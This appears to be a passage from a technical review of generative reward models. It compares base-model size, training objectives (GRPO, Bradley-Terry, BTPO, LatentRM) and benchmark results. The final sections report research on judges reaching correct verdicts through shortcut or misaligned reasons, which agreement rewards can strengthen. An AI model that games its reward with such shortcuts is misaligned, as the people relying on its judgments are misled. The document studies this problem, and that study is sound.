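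The training data may also matter. J1's training data included 5,000 mathematics problems where the worse answer had the wrong result, which is close to what RM-Bench and JudgeBench test. NVIDIA's annotators judged general quality, and for code they also considered comments and style. A base model that can already check solutions would need less training to do so. But the Bradley-Terry model did well in mathematics after training on NVIDIA's pairs, so those pairs evidently contained enough information about correctness for that method.

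No experiment distinguishes between these explanations. The two projects show that an instruction-tuned model with 70 billion parameters can be a strong enough base, and that NVIDIA's recipe worked with the reasoning model but not with the ordinary one.

### J1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters

Whitehouse and colleagues used the same data and almost the same training for both sizes of J1, which makes it easier to see what a larger base model contributes. The smaller model started from Llama 3.1 and the larger from the slightly newer Llama 3.3. The table gives accuracy for the pairwise versions before and after training. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a pair counts as correct only if the judge is right with the two responses in both orders.

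| Benchmark | 8B, untrained | 8B, trained | 70B, untrained | 70B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 56.4% | 60.3% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| PPE, correctness | 54.7% | 59.2% | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| RewardBench | 69.5% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 54.0% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench | 32.3% | 42.0% | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2% | 48.3% | 52.2% | 69.3% |

On four of the six benchmarks, the untrained 70B model judges better than the trained 8B model. On those four, a developer who could afford to run the larger model would have gained more from prompting it than from training the smaller one.

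In the table, the 8B model gained 12 points on average from training and the 70B model gained 9.5, so training doesn't always help a stronger model more. The larger model gained less partly because it had less room to improve, especially on RewardBench. It gained more than the 8B model on PPE correctness and JudgeBench, where the judge must tell right answers from wrong ones. On the human votes it gained almost nothing, so starting from a stronger model did little to help reinforcement learning capture ordinary human preferences.

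The PPE figures come from a single random order of the two answers. When the verdict must be right in both orders, accuracy on PPE correctness falls from 59.2% to 39.1% for the 8B model and from 72.9% to 61.2% for the 70B model, which widens the gap between them from 14 points to 22. The 70B model reverses its verdict in 21.9% of pairs when the answers are swapped, compared with 36.8% for the 8B model. When it gives the same verdict in both orders, it is right in 78% of pairs, compared with 62% for the 8B model.

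The choice of rule also affects the comparison with scalar models, whose scores don't depend on the order of the responses. DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model scores 66.7% on PPE correctness under either rule. The 70B version of J1 scores 6 points higher than that when tested in a single order, but 5.5 points lower when it must be right in both orders. Averaging J1's accuracy over the two orders is fairer, and gives 72.6%. The same average for the 8B version is 58.8%, well below the scalar model. Whether J1 scores higher than the scalar model here therefore depends on the size of J1's base model, although the scalar model also differs from J1 in size, base model and data.

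Position bias isn't the only reason the small model does worse. The pointwise versions of J1, which read one answer at a time, also improve with size, from 53.8% to 65.0% on PPE correctness, even though the larger one produces more ties. If tied pairs counted as half right, the scores would be 58.5% and 71.9%, almost the same as for the pairwise models.

### Instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained starts

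RM-R1 also compares kinds of base model. Chen and colleagues trained it at three sizes, once from an instruction-tuned Qwen model and once from a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 at each size. The mathematics column is part of RM-Bench, and the average covers the three full benchmarks.

| Base model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, mathematics | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, instruction-tuned | 85.2% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 73.9% |
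| 7B, distilled | 80.1% | 72.4% | 83.9% | 55.1% | 69.2% |
| 14B, instruction-tuned | 88.2% | 76.1% | 75.4% | 69.2% | 77.8% |
| 14B, distilled | 88.9% | 81.5% | 90.5% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| 32B, instruction-tuned | 91.4% | 79.1% | 80.2% | 73.0% | 81.2% |
| 32B, distilled | 90.9% | 83.9% | 91.8% | 69.8% | 81.5% |

Distilled and instruction-tuned base models both improve with size, but their strengths differ. In mathematics, the distilled 7B model beats the instruction-tuned 32B model. On RMB, which covers everyday scenarios, the distilled 7B model scores 55.1%, 11 points below the instruction-tuned 7B model. DeepSeek made its distilled 7B model from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics and the two larger ones from general Qwen models, which may explain why the smallest does badly outside mathematics.

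A "strong base model" can mean several things. NVIDIA succeeded with a reasoning model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which contain a lot of mathematics and code. On a benchmark such as RMB, starting from a reasoning-trained model would probably have helped less, and at 7 billion parameters it could even have hurt.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because only the instruction-tuned models were trained on judging traces before reinforcement learning. At 32 billion parameters, they did as well overall as the models already trained in reasoning, so a few thousand such traces seem able to replace much of the general training in reasoning.

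Chen and colleagues also claim that larger models gain more from their training. They measured the improvement over the untrained model at the three sizes, found that it grew roughly in a straight line, and extended the line to 3 and 72 billion parameters. Three points from one model family are weak evidence, and in J1 the average gains were smaller for larger models.

The value of the warm start at 32 billion parameters is also less certain than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. The first version reported a RewardBench score of 92.9% for the full instruction-tuned model, with 3.1 points coming from the warm start. The later figures are 91.4% and 0.6 points. Smaller models seem to need the warm start more, since without the supervised stage, performance fell far more for Wu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model than for their 8-billion-parameter one. But a warm start isn't always enough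 to make a small model perform well, as Feng and colleagues' test of the 7B version of RM-R1 showed.

### Scalar models depend on their base too

Dependence on the base model is a particular weakness of generative models only if scalar models depend on it less. Chen and colleagues argue that they do, because Skywork's older scalar models with 8 and 27 billion parameters often differ by less than a point, as on RM-Bench, where they score 70.1% and 70.5%. But the smaller model is built on Llama and the larger on Gemma, so the comparison mixes size with model family. On RMB, the smaller model is ahead by 9 points.

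A larger base model brought no clear benefit in a comparison of two scalar reward models from the InternLM2 family. The 20-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter one on RM-Bench (68.3% versus 67.1%) but lower on RMB (62.9% versus 67.1%).

Skywork's newer scalar models show a stronger effect. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, the version built on Qwen3 8B beats the one built on Qwen3 0.6B by 8.5 points on RewardBench, 8.2 on RM-Bench and 5.8 on JudgeBench. The first two differences are about as large as those between the 8B and 70B versions of J1. The model family also matters, and a good base for a generative reward model isn't necessarily a good base for a scalar one. At 8 billion parameters, the version built on Llama 3.1 beats the one built on Qwen3 by 10 points on RM-Bench and almost 7 on JudgeBench, even though Qwen3 is newer and better at reasoning.

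Scalar models therefore also depend on their base model, but in these experiments a weaker base reduced their accuracy somewhat and did not make training fail. In Feng and colleagues' mathematics test, for example, the Bradley-Terry model did well with all four base models, while the generative models trained with GRPO never reached 60%.

A failed training run also wastes more compute when the reward model is generative. On the full NVIDIA collection, the Bradley-Terry model took 30 node-hours to train and the generative model took 3,264, with eight H100 processors per node. With the compute for one generative run, a developer could train Bradley-Terry models from about 100 different base models and keep the best.

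### Newer small models

Many developers now avoid the problem by starting from a model that can already reason. J1 is the main success without such a model or a warm start. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had a working generative reward model but used their scalar models to train a policy, and described the generative ones as much less practical for this because of the compute they need.

*JudgeLRM* (2025) was among the early papers to report strong results from small judges, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues cite it as an example of training by reinforcement learning alone. Wu and colleagues' results are easier to compare with the systems above because they use the same benchmarks. On RM-Bench, their reasoning judge built on Qwen3 8B scores about 16 points higher than the better 7B version of RM-R1 and 4 points higher than the best 32B version. On RewardBench, the newer 8B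 judge matches the older 32B ones.

Stronger small models thus seem to have eased the problem considerably, although the recipes and training data differ too. Even when trained to name the better answer at once, without written reasoning, Qwen3 scored 80.3% on RM-Bench, above every instruction-tuned version of RM-R1. This also limits how far the results of Feng and colleagues apply today, since all four of their base models date from 2024. Repeating their test with a current small model would probably show a smaller gap.

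## Whether the training objective is at fault

Feng and colleagues instead blame the failures of small generative reward models on the agreement reward, which in their view treats a human preference like the answer to a mathematics problem and discards the statistical model behind the Bradley-Terry loss. They changed the objective but kept the small base models and the written reasoning, and the result beat the plain Bradley-Terry model. If they are right, part of the apparent need for strong base models comes from the training objective.

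Feng and colleagues claim that earlier reinforcement-learning methods give all preference pairs the same weight, so the model overfits the pairs it has already learned and neglects the ones it gets wrong. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, produces a large gradient on a pair that the model ranks wrongly and almost none on one it has learned.

### How hard each objective pushes on a pair

For one preference pair, let p be the probability that a sampled verdict is right. (In a pointwise model, p is the probability that the chosen answer gets the higher written score.) The agreement reward averages p, so plain reward maximisation follows the gradient of p. Maximum likelihood follows the gradient of log p, which is the gradient of p divided by p. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) when each reward is 0 or 1. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*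 (2026) lists the weight that each method puts on the gradient of p:

- plain reward maximisation: 1
- GRPO: 1/√(p(1 − p))
- log-likelihood: 1/p

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following weights, which are a calculation and not a measurement from any training run.

| Probability of a right verdict | Plain reward | GRPO | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
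| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

Equal weighting is therefore a fair description of plain reward maximisation but not of GRPO, which most generative reward models use. GRPO gives extra weight to a pair the model gets wrong nine times out of ten, but it gives the same extra weight to a pair the model gets right nine times out of ten. Log-likelihood gives the first pair nine times the weight of the second.

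These weights multiply the gradient of p, which is itself small when p is near 0 or 1 because almost all the samples then agree. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) avoids this complication by measuring how strongly each method pushes along the difference between the average gradient of the correct outputs and that of the incorrect ones. This strength is p(1 − p) for plain reward maximisation and √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO. The same measure gives 1 − p for log-likelihood, which is the weight in the Bradley-Terry loss.

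| Probability of a right verdict | Plain reward | GRPO | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

On this measure, plain reward maximisation gives less weight to a pair the model badly misjudges than to one it gets right about half the time, which is worse than weighting all pairs equally. GRPO follows the same pattern, but its weights vary less between pairs.

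The middle row matters most for a weak judge. If a model guesses on every pair, GRPO and log-likelihood weight all the pairs identically. The weights diverge only once the model makes confident judgments, some right and some wrong. So this part of the diagnosis doesn't explain why GRPO left most of the small models near chance in mathematics, unless those models were confidently wrong on some pairs from the start.

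Position bias is one such opinion. Suppose a pairwise judge picks the first answer nine times out of ten, whatever the answers contain, and is given every pair in both orders. When the better answer comes second, GRPO strengthens the rare verdicts for the second position. When the better answer comes first, GRPO weakens those verdicts by the same amount, so the two updates cancel. Log-likelihood training corrects the bias because its update is nine times larger when the better answer comes second. Its average loss is 1.20 for the biased judge and 0.69 for one that tosses a fair coin, while both receive the same average agreement reward. The cancellation under GRPO may explain why training J1 on both orders did not reduce its reversed verdicts on PPE.

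The difference between the GRPO and log-likelihood weights is smaller when each pair gets only a few samples. The formulas apply to large numbers of samples per pair, but with eight samples and p = 0.1, 43% of groups contain no correct verdict. Averaged over all groups of eight, GRPO's weight on the gradient of p falls from 3.3 to about 2.3, and a sampled version of the log-likelihood weight falls from 10 to between 5 and 6.

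*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also tests whether the weights matter in practice, though not on reward models. Its method, MaxRL, sums the gradients of the correct samples and divides by the number of correct samples, whereas plain reinforcement learning divides by the number of all samples. As the number of samples grows, the resulting weight approaches 1/p. On a standard image-classification task, plain reinforcement learning made no meaningful progress from a low starting accuracy, while MaxRL with enough samples closely followed ordinary supervised training. In mathematics, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four test sets.

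Little of this carries over directly to preference pairs. The image classifier started with a very low chance of a right answer, where 1/p differs most from the other weights, while a judge with two options starts near one half. In mathematics, MaxRL most improved the chance that at least one of many sampled solutions is correct. That measure is useless for a judge, because giving both possible verdicts always includes the correct one.

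### Noisy labels and the choice of objective

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, doubt that any of these weightings is better in principle. They show that each algorithm maximises an increasing function of p. The function is p itself for plain reward maximisation, close to the arcsine of √p for GRPO, and close to log p for methods that train only on correct samples. All of these are highest when p is 1, so a flexible enough model that reached the best solution would end up in the same place whichever function it was trained on, although the route might differ. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p, and they compare the dispute to the one between log loss and hinge loss in classification, where the best choice varies by task.

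They assume that each question has correct answers that the model could always give. Human preferences don't fit this assumption because annotators disagree. Suppose that 70% of annotators would prefer the shorter of two answers, and that the data contain many similar pairs with one vote each. A model maximising expected agreement does best by naming the shorter answer every time. GRPO's objective has the same solution. Log-likelihood is highest when the model names the shorter answer 70% of the time, so its probabilities reflect how divided annotators are.

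This partly supports the criticism that the agreement reward discards the preference likelihood. But both models in the example rank the shorter answer first, so a benchmark that counts correct rankings would not distinguish them. One drawback of the likelihood is that it gives heavy weight to mislabelled pairs, as the Bradley-Terry loss does.

### Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization

Feng and colleagues' method, Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO), keeps the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that one answer is preferred to another and incorporates written reasoning into it.

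It first redefines the score. The model reads one answer, writes a reasoning trace about it, and is then asked a fixed question such as "Is this response good?" A program reads the probability that the model's next token would be "Yes" and uses it as the score. The model never has to write a number or a verdict, so it can't get the format wrong, and two answers will almost never tie.

The model could write many different traces about the same answer, so Feng and colleagues treat the trace as an unobserved variable and average over it. Let u be the average probability of "Yes" over all the traces the model might write about the chosen answer, and v the same average for the rejected answer. These averages take the place of the strengths in the original Bradley-Terry model:

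P(chosen beats rejected) = u / (u + v).

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which is hard to compute because u and v are averages over too many traces to list. Methods usually handle the logarithm of such an average with Jensen's inequality, which states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. They maximise the average of the logarithms, which is easy to estimate from samples and is a lower bound on the true value. This does not work here because the log-probability is log u minus log(u + v), and a lower bound on log(u + v) gives no lower bound on the difference.

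Feng and colleagues work out the gradient instead:

gradient of the loss = −[v / (u + v)] × (gradient of log u − gradient of log v).

The factor in square brackets, called the misalignment weight, is the model's current probability that the rejected answer wins. It is the same as the weight in the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The rest of the formula still contains averages over traces, which the method estimates from samples. The gradient of log u is the gradient of u divided by u. If the model has sampled traces o₁ to oₙ about the chosen answer, and qᵢ is the probability of "Yes" after trace oᵢ, the estimate is

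gradient of log u ≈ Σ wᵢ × (gradient of log qᵢ + gradient of log-probability of oᵢ), where wᵢ = qᵢ / (q₁ + … + qₙ).

The first gradient in the brackets trains the scoring by making "Yes" more probable after a given trace. The second trains the reasoning by making the trace itself more probable, in proportion to its share of the total "Yes" probability. Both gradients have the opposite sign for the rejected answer.

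Feng and colleagues sample four traces per answer. In the ocean example, suppose the probabilities of "Yes" after the four traces are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 for "Dolphin and shark", and 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 for the longer answer. The averages are then u = 0.6 and v = 0.8. The model gives the human choice, "Dolphin and shark", a probability of 0.6/1.4 = 0.43, so the misalignment weight is 0.57. Among the traces for that answer, the first gets a share of 0.38 and the last 0.13. If training later brings u to 0.9 and v to 0.1, the weight drops to 0.1 and the pair has little further influence.

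(The paper's formula for estimating the misalignment weight has the chosen answer's probabilities on top of the fraction. This is presumably a misprint, because the derivation needs the rejected answer's probabilities there.)

Because u and v cannot exceed 1, the model can only predict a strong preference by giving the rejected answer a very low probability of "Yes". If two answers score 0.95 and 0.80, the predicted preference for the first is just 54%. To be 90% sure of the human choice, the model must score the rejected answer at 0.11 or lower, even if that answer is quite good. Training therefore rewards the model for saying "No" to every answer that came second, although its task is to judge whether each answer is good.

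BTPO still uses GRPO to update the reasoning, with each trace's share as its reward. The version of GRPO that Feng and colleagues print subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which departs from the gradient they derived. In the ocean example, the four traces about the chosen answer would get advantages of +1.18, +0.78, −0.78 and −1.18. Probabilities of 0.62, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.58 would give similar advantages, from +1.26 to −1.26, even though the traces would barely differ in their effect on the score. The misalignment weight must be applied after this step, because the division would cancel any factor common to the whole group. The estimate is also rough with only four traces. It is consistent, meaning that its error vanishes as the number of samples grows, but it is biased when that number is small.

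### What BTPO gained

BTPO used the same base models, preference pairs and single greedy judgment as the GRPO models in the comparison. The table gives its accuracy, with its lead over the Bradley-Terry model in brackets.

| Base model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.5% (+1.4) | 58.7% (+1.7) | 85.4% (+9.1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.4% (+2.5) | 60.1% (+1.4) | 87.6% (+3.1) |
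| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.5% (+1.3) | 61.4% (+2.7) | 81.6% (+4.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% (+4.8) | 65.2% (+1.8) | 84.2% (+3.8) |

The average lead is 2.5 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.9 on instruction following and 5.1 on mathematics, where GRPO had done worst. Several of the twelve individual leads are small enough to be chance on test sets of 800 to 1,000 pairs, but all are in the same direction. With the paper's other set of scores for Qwen2.5 7B, the lead for that model would be 2.7 points on instruction following and 0.9 on mathematics.

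Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters reached 85.4% in mathematics when trained with BTPO without a warm start, while the two GRPO versions scored 50%. Feng and colleagues print a trace in which the BTPO version judges a solution that simplifies √242 to 22. The model works through the factors, arrives at 11√2 and calls the solution incorrect. A 3-billion-parameter model from 2024 could evidently reason well enough to judge school mathematics, but it did not learn to do so from GRPO under the prompt and settings that Feng and colleagues used.

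### What removing the weight does

Feng and colleagues ran two further experiments on Llama 3.2 3B to find out where the improvement comes from. In the first, they removed the misalignment weight from BTPO. In the second, they had the untrained Llama model write traces in advance and trained a Bradley-Terry model to score each answer together with its trace. The table also includes the GRPO models for comparison.

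| Method, all from Llama 3.2 3B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTPO | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |
| BTPO without the misalignment weight | 59.1% | 58.5% | 62.1% |
| Bradley-Terry | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| Bradley-Terry with traces written in advance | 69.1% | 59.6% | 78.1% |
| GRPO, pairwise | 63.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| GRPO, pointwise | 55.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

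Without the weight, accuracy fell by 11.4 points on helpfulness and harmlessness and by 19.5 points on mathematics. Feng and colleagues take this as confirmation that earlier generative models underperformed because they lacked the weight.

The ablation shows that BTPO needs its weight, but it is much weaker evidence that GRPO suffers from lacking one. Without the weight, BTPO raises log u and lowers log v with the same force on every pair, however well the model already ranks it. It then maximises log u − log v, which has no upper limit because v can always move closer to zero, so the model can keep collecting gains from pairs it has already learned. This differs from the agreement reward, which can't exceed 1 and whose push fades as the verdicts become reliable.

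The last rows of the table also suggest that the weight explains only part of BTPO's advantage. Without the weight, BTPO still beat pointwise GRPO on all three tasks, by 3.3, 8.5 and 12.1 points. On instruction following, the weight accounts for only 2.9 of the 11.4 points between pointwise GRPO and full BTPO. Unlike pointwise GRPO, BTPO takes the score from a probability, rewards traces by degree instead of all or nothing, and trains the scoring step directly by gradient. It also can't lose points for bad formatting or ties.

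Traces written in advance by the untrained model changed the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy by less than a point on every task, so they were of almost no use to it. BTPO beat this control by 1.4, 1.8 and 3.5 points, and Feng and colleagues conclude that BTPO's traces became more informative through training. That is plausible, but the control uses a scalar head where BTPO uses the probability of "Yes", and the control's traces come from a fixed model. A cleaner test would have been to train a Bradley-Terry model on the traces BTPO writes at the end of its training.

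### LatentRM

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also combines reasoning with a preference likelihood, but divides the work between two networks. Its system, LatentRM, comes from Peking University and Tencent and starts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

The first network, the generator, reads a prompt with all its candidate answers, then writes criteria, an evaluation of each answer, and a score for each from 0.0 to 10.0. The second network starts as a copy of the first but has a scalar head. It reads the prompt, the answers and the generator's text, and computes its own score for each answer from the hidden state just before the generator's written score. The system outputs these scalar scores and uses the written ones only as part of the text.

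The human labels may rank more than two answers, so Lee and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which generalizes Bradley-Terry from two answers to longer rankings. It calculates the probability of a ranking by multiplying the probability that the top answer beats all the others by the probability that the second beats all those below it, and so on down the list.

In each training step, the generator writes eight traces for the same input. The scalar network reads each trace and assigns a probability to the human ranking, which it learns to raise by ordinary supervised training. The generator's reward for the trace is the logarithm of this probability. Lee and colleagues subtract the average of the eight rewards from each reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose the probability is 0.8 after one trace and 0.4 after another. The rewards are −0.22 and −0.92, so training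 favours the first trace even if both end in the right written scores, in which case an agreement reward would be the same for both.

Unlike Critique-out-Loud, which learned to write critiques by imitating a stronger model, LatentRM's generator learns from whether its own text helped the scalar network.

LatentRM maximises the lower bound that BTPO could not use, which is possible because its generator reads all the answers at once. Each trace yields a complete probability for the human ranking, and the likelihood is a simple average of those probabilities. BTPO generates separate traces for each answer, so it has to average over traces before forming the ratio.

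The lower bound penalizes an occasional very misleading trace much more than the direct likelihood does when the other traces are good. If the human ranking has a probability of 0.9 after one trace and 0.1 after another, the likelihood is their average, 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. The lower bound is the average of the two logarithms, −1.20. If the lower probability falls to 0.01, the logarithm of the likelihood drops only to −0.79, but the bound drops to −2.36. The bound may well be the better target for a reward model that gives a single judgment, since no second trace will make up for a bad one. The direct likelihood fits better if the developer averages over many traces.

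### Scores written as text

Lee and colleagues motivate their design with a comparison that suggests another cause. They trained a generative model with reinforcement learning to write scores that match the human ranking, and trained a scalar model to score the answers from the text preceding those written scores. Both started from the same Qwen3 model. Over one pass through the training data, the scalar scores agreed with the human ranking markedly better than the written ones. Both models had access to the reasoning, so the weakness in this comparison was in how the generative model turned its reasoning into scores, or in how it learned to do so.

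The held-out test data give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Kendall's τ measures agreement as the share of answer pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| System | What the generator's reward measures | Final scores | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | Rank agreement of its written scores | Written | 0.588 |
| Combined model | Rank agreement of its written scores | From a scalar head | 0.706 |
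| LatentRM | Log-likelihood of the human ranking | From a scalar head | 0.712 |

Adding the scalar head raised τ by 0.118, or about 6 more correctly ordered pairs per 100. Changing the generator's reward from rank agreement to log-likelihood raised τ by 0.006, or about 0.3 pairs per 100. Each system was trained only once, so the 0.006 gain could easily be due to chance. LatentRM's lead over the combined model on outside benchmarks is similarly small.

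A generator trained on something very close to the agreement reward wrote text that was nearly as useful to a scalar head as text from a generator trained on the likelihood. This counts against the view that the agreement reward ruins the reasoning. Lee and colleagues also found that when the written scores contradicted the human ranking, the scalar head often still got the order right, more often in LatentRM than in the combined model. The traces in those cases held useful evidence that the written scores didn't reflect.

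One reason may be that a written score is coarse. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) examines this in OPRM, a model that writes no reasoning. OPRM reads one answer, and a program takes the probabilities that OPRM assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as its next token. Suppose the digits 6, 7 and 8 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for one answer, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for another. The most probable digit is 7 for both, so writing only that digit would produce a tie. The weighted averages are 7.3 and 6.7, so the first answer scores higher. In the experiments, using the most probable digit instead of the average lowered performance by 8.7 to 17.5%, mainly because of ties.

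OPRM's training objective is closely related to the agreement reward. It is the logarithm of the probability that a digit drawn for the chosen answer exceeds one drawn for the rejected answer. The pointwise agreement reward, averaged over samples, is the same probability without the logarithm. In the example, the first answer wins 56% of the draws, ties 33% and loses 11%. If people chose that answer, 44% of the samples would earn no reward, even though the weighted averages rank the answers correctly. Replacing OPRM's loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered performance by only 1.1 to 2.1%, a drop several times smaller than the one caused by reading the score badly.

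This doesn't settle how much a reasoning model loses by writing its scores. J1 can write scores in steps of 0.1, which allows many more values than nine digits do, and its pairwise form names a winner and needs no scores. Coarse scores can't explain why the pairwise GRPO models in the test by Feng and colleagues did so badly in mathematics.

LatentRM's results also do not isolate the effect of the score's form. Its scalar head replaces text with a number, but it also adds a second network of the same size, trained by supervised learning on the likelihood. The written scores came from reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen scores that the model happened to sample. BTPO has the same problem because it changed both the objective and the way of reading the score. Both papers therefore compare written scores trained with the agreement reward to numerical scores trained on the likelihood.

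Determining whether the training objective or the written scores and verdicts are at fault would take two experiments that none of these papers reports. The first would keep written verdicts and the ordinary 1-or-0 reward, but replace GRPO's weighting with one like MaxRL's. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, this means changing one line of a standard program. If the small models then learned to judge mathematics, GRPO's weighting would be at fault. The second would keep the scalar head or the "Yes" probability, but train it to maximise expected agreement, without the logarithm. If that model did about as well as BTPO, the written scores and verdicts would be at fault.

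The evidence suggests that the training objective is partly at fault. BTPO shows that a small base model can learn to reason about preferences when both the objective and the output change, and LatentRM suggests that the output and how it is trained matter more than the generator's reward. Yet J1, RM-R1 and the Qwen3 judge by Wu and colleagues all learned from the agreement reward and wrote their verdicts as text, so neither feature prevents a capable model from becoming a good judge. Running BTPO and GRPO from the same Qwen3 model would show how much of BTPO's advantage remains when the base model can already reason.

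## Whether correct verdicts rest on sound reasons

The agreement reward depends only on the verdict, so a judge can earn it even when its reason for picking the answer people preferred is wrong or trivial. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this spurious correctness in *R-Align*.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues at Alibaba give an example in which a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge calls both factually correct and prefers the first because it has a better structure. The human reviewer also preferred the first, but because the second contains historical errors. The judge missed those errors but would still earn the full reward because it chose the same answer as the reviewer.

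A model that reasons badly about a mathematics problem is unlikely to arrive at a correct answer such as 11√2. Zongqi Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare several models' MATH-500 solutions with reference solutions, and found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model. A judge choosing between two responses, by contrast, can guess the right verdict half the time.

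### How often the reasons are flawed

To measure the problem in judging, Wang and colleagues used the validation set of HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's preference dataset, because its annotators explained their choices in writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the core arguments, those strong enough to justify the choice on their own, from the human's critique and the judge's. It then counted the matches, treating two arguments as a match only if they made the same point for or against the same answer.

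The similarity score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's core arguments that the human also gave) and recall (the share of the human's core arguments that the judge found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A critique with a score of 0.5 or less counts as flawed. Critiques were flawed for 44.2% of the correct verdicts from the distilled 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, 33.6% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.1% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

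Suppose a judge gets 60 of 100 verdicts right during training. If its correct verdicts rest on bad reasoning as often as RM-R1's do, about 26 of the 60 rewards strengthen bad reasoning.

Even so, training doesn't favour bad reasoning on average. If all 40 wrong verdicts also have flawed critiques, only 26 of the 66 flawed critiques (39%) are rewarded, compared with all 34 sound ones. If all 100 critiques are treated as one GRPO group, the sound ones get an advantage of +0.82 and the flawed ones an average of −0.42. Lucky verdicts therefore slow learning but don't reverse it. The greater danger is a shortcut that predicts the label well. If praising the more detailed answer usually leads to the right verdict, it is rewarded almost as often as careful checking, so training does little to encourage checking.

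Lai and colleagues measured spurious correctness by using Gemini 3 Pro to compare the tested judge's reasons with a reference explanation for each pair. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged the human reviewers' comments into one explanation. RewardBench 2 and the human votes in PPE have no comments, so Gemini was given the label and explained why the preferred answer was better. Gemini 3 Pro then identified the factors that decided each reference explanation and checked whether the tested judge had named them. Vague reasons, such as "one answer is more detailed", did not count.

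The table gives each judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the share of its correct verdicts that had misaligned reasons on each test.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, RewardBench 2 | Spurious, PPE human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM 32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| RM-R1 32B, distilled | 73.2% | 50.7% | 25.0% | 46.5% |
| RM-R1 32B, instruction-tuned | 75.1% | 32.9% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
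| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |

GPT-5 is only about one point more accurate than RRM 32B on HelpSteer3, but its rate of spurious correctness is a fifth as high. The two versions of RM-R1 also differ in this rate. The instruction-tuned version was trained on judgments by stronger models before reinforcement learning, which may have taught it to give better reasons, but the two versions also had different base models.

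### What training on verdicts does to the reasons

These rates don't show whether the agreement reward caused the problem, since Qwen3-14B had no training as a judge and still gave misaligned reasons for 40% of its correct verdicts. Testing for that effect requires measuring the same model before and after training.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Binghai Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also from Alibaba, did this with a measure called rationale consistency. GPT-5 split each human explanation in HelpSteer3 into separate points. The judge listed its five main reasons, and another language model matched them to the human points, using each reason at most once. The score is the average share of human points matched by the judge's reasons.

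In one example, the task is to write advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the right answer. o3 found that the other answer exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini praised the chosen answer for its emoji and for a heading that labeled the ads as under 100 characters. Its reasons matched none of the four points that humans gave.

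Training on the agreement reward lowered rationale consistency from 0.251 to 0.211 on HelpSteer3, and from 0.239 to 0.168 on creative writing, which a different group of annotators had labelled. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. A second judge, which also had to give the human reasons, earned almost the same reward for its verdicts throughout training. The first judge had evidently found cheaper ways to reach verdicts that were about as accurate. (Binghai Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but they mean only a right verdict for a wrong reason, not an intention to deceive.)

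Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in one of two models. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. For Qwen3-8B, spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3, from 45.8% to 44.6%, and rose by one or two points on the other two tests. Training on verdicts alone can therefore improve a model's accuracy while making its reasons worse.

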